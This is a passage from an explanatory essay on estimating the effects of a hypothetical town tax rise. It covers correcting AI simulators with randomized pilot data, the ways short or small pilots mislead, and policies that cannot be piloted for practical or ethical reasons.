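Suppose 200 households pay 40%, and their results imply a tax base of 80. The simulator predicted 86 for these households and 84 for 10,000 others. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 80 − (86 − 84) = 78. The simulator is 6 too high for the pilot households, but the same error affects both predictions and cancels out. The calculation uses only the difference between the two predictions, which suggests that the 200 households were slightly more willing to stay than typical ones.

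As the samples grow, the estimate approaches the true value, and its 95% ranges contain that value about 95% of the time, however inaccurate the simulator is. The researcher can also choose λ, the weight given to the simulator, so that the estimate is at least as precise as one from the pilot alone. If the simulator is useless, this λ will be near zero.

This guarantee holds only if the real and simulated households come from the same population, or the researcher adjusts for known differences between them. The simulator's training data must not include either sample. Both samples must be large enough, because the correction can be very inaccurate in a small pilot.

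The gains so far have been modest. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined estimate was at most as precise as one based on 11,275 human decisions alone. For a simple average, the formula gives a gain of that size when the correlation between simulated and real answers is about 0.35. With a correlation of 0.8, the same combination would be as precise as about 24,000 human decisions, so a better simulator could make the method much more useful.

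The guarantee does not cover a policy without human data, even if the simulator is very good. In Hullman and colleagues' framework, each case includes a person's characteristics and the treatment they received, and the real and simulated cases must come from the same distribution. The 10,000 simulated households therefore have to be paying 40%, like the 200 real ones, and the council has no value for H at 60%.

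Subtracting the 6-point error found at 40% from the simulator's prediction at 60% would again assume that its errors don't change with the rate. Reweighting the sample wouldn't help either, because it includes no households at 60%.

Hullman and colleagues describe a method for learning about scenarios that no human has faced, which Manning and Horton demonstrated in 2025. Researchers list every scenario they care about, test a random selection on people, and use the results to estimate the simulator's average accuracy over the whole list. The council could list the thirty whole-number rates from 31% to 60% and run pilots at ten of them, drawn at random, to get a fair estimate of the simulator's average error across all thirty. But an optimizer tends to select rates for which the simulator's predictions are too optimistic, so the error at the chosen rate could be much larger than the average.

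### When a pilot misleads

The council wants to know how a large, permanent policy would affect everybody, but a pilot measures how a small, temporary one affects the people who take part. These effects can differ for several reasons.

First, a small pilot does not show effects on the wider market, such as the town's shops closing once the tax base falls below 70. If 5% of households pay 60% in a pilot and respond as A predicts, the town's base falls only from 90 to 88.5 and the shops stay open. The council would then forecast revenue of 36 for the full policy, but it would collect only 24 because the shops would close. Sampling more households would make the forecast more precise but would not correct this error.

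Spillovers into the comparison group can bias a pilot just as they can a natural experiment. A shopkeeper in the pilot might register her business under the name of a brother who still pays 30%, which would make the loss look too large. Under the full policy her brother would pay 60% too, so registering under his name would save her nothing.

Participants may behave differently because they know the pilot will end. Few families would sell a house to avoid one year of higher tax, so a short pilot can understate how many would leave under a permanent one. But someone who plans to sell a business could wait until the year is over, which would make the pilot overstate the lasting loss of revenue. Stockholm's seven-month trial of congestion charges gave drivers little reason to move or change jobs.

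A pilot's results also depend on where it is run, since a district of homeowners would respond differently from one full of tenants. If the council asks for volunteers, it will probably attract people with strong ties to the town. The 2025 game had a similar limitation, since all its players came from the United Kingdom and the United States and the researchers did not record their age or income.

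Finally, people may need time to adjust. Koster and colleagues measured this in a later experiment where 80 groups played three games in a row under either the retrained rule or the proportional rule. Players under the retrained rule kept more in total in the third game than in the first, while those under the proportional rule kept less. The advantage of the retrained rule was statistically clear in the first game (p = 0.026) and much clearer by the third (p < 0.001), so a pilot of one game would have understated it.

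A short pilot can also overstate a policy's effect. *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025) tested how default amounts affect what players take from a shared resource. A default that favoured restraint reduced what people took at first, and a greedy default increased it. Both effects faded until players behaved like those with no default, and the effect of the restrained default faded faster. Someone who stopped the experiment early would have concluded that a well-chosen default protects the resource. Since the earlier effect grew and these disappeared, the council can't apply a standard correction to short pilots.

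An agency running a pilot can test whether households' response to a new rate depends on how many of their neighbours pay it by charging the rate to 10% of households in one group of districts, 50% in another and 90% in a third. It can also track the effect month by month and extend the pilot if the effect is still changing at the end.

The modeller can also run the simulator under the pilot's conditions, with the same share of households and the same end date, and compare its prediction with the result. A simulator that predicts the pilot correctly is a better guide to the full policy than one that doesn't. The council would still depend on the simulator for anything that happens only at full scale, such as the shops closing.

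### Policies that nobody can pilot

Some policies can't be tried on only part of a population. A central bank sets one interest rate for a whole currency, so it can't test a new rate on a random tenth of borrowers. A new voting system for the national parliament has to cover the whole country before anyone can see which government it produces.

Some policies are irreversible. A region that closes its only hospital for a year as a test can't expect the same staff to return. Building one section of a railway is expensive and shows little about how many people would use the complete line.

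Choosing at random who gets a policy can also be unethical. An official who believes that an evacuation order will save lives can't withhold it from half a crowd, and few people would accept cutting housing support for randomly chosen families to measure how many become homeless. Zheng and colleagues mention ethical questions and the limited opportunities for real policy experiments when they argue for simulation. Evidence from randomized pilots is often unavailable for the policies that people most need to simulate.

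Authorities can sometimes pilot part of a policy that a simulator recommends. For example, emergency planners can compare two announcements in a drill by counting how many people go to the correct exit. This tests whether people understand the words, but not how they would respond if they were frightened or searching for a missing child.

The town's 60% rate is hard to pilot for a similar reason. The council could make a pilot fairer by compensating participants, but refunding the extra tax would remove the incentive it wants to study. A fixed payment would be better. A household with a taxable value of $10,000 now pays $3,000 and would pay $6,000 in the pilot. If the council gives the household $3,000 even if it moves away, it still saves $6,000 in tax by leaving. But a household that stays is no poorer than before, so the pilot can't show how families respond when a tax leaves them short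 of money.

Compensation doesn't undo every harm. A council can end a pilot after a year, but a family that sold its house in the third month may not be able to buy it back.
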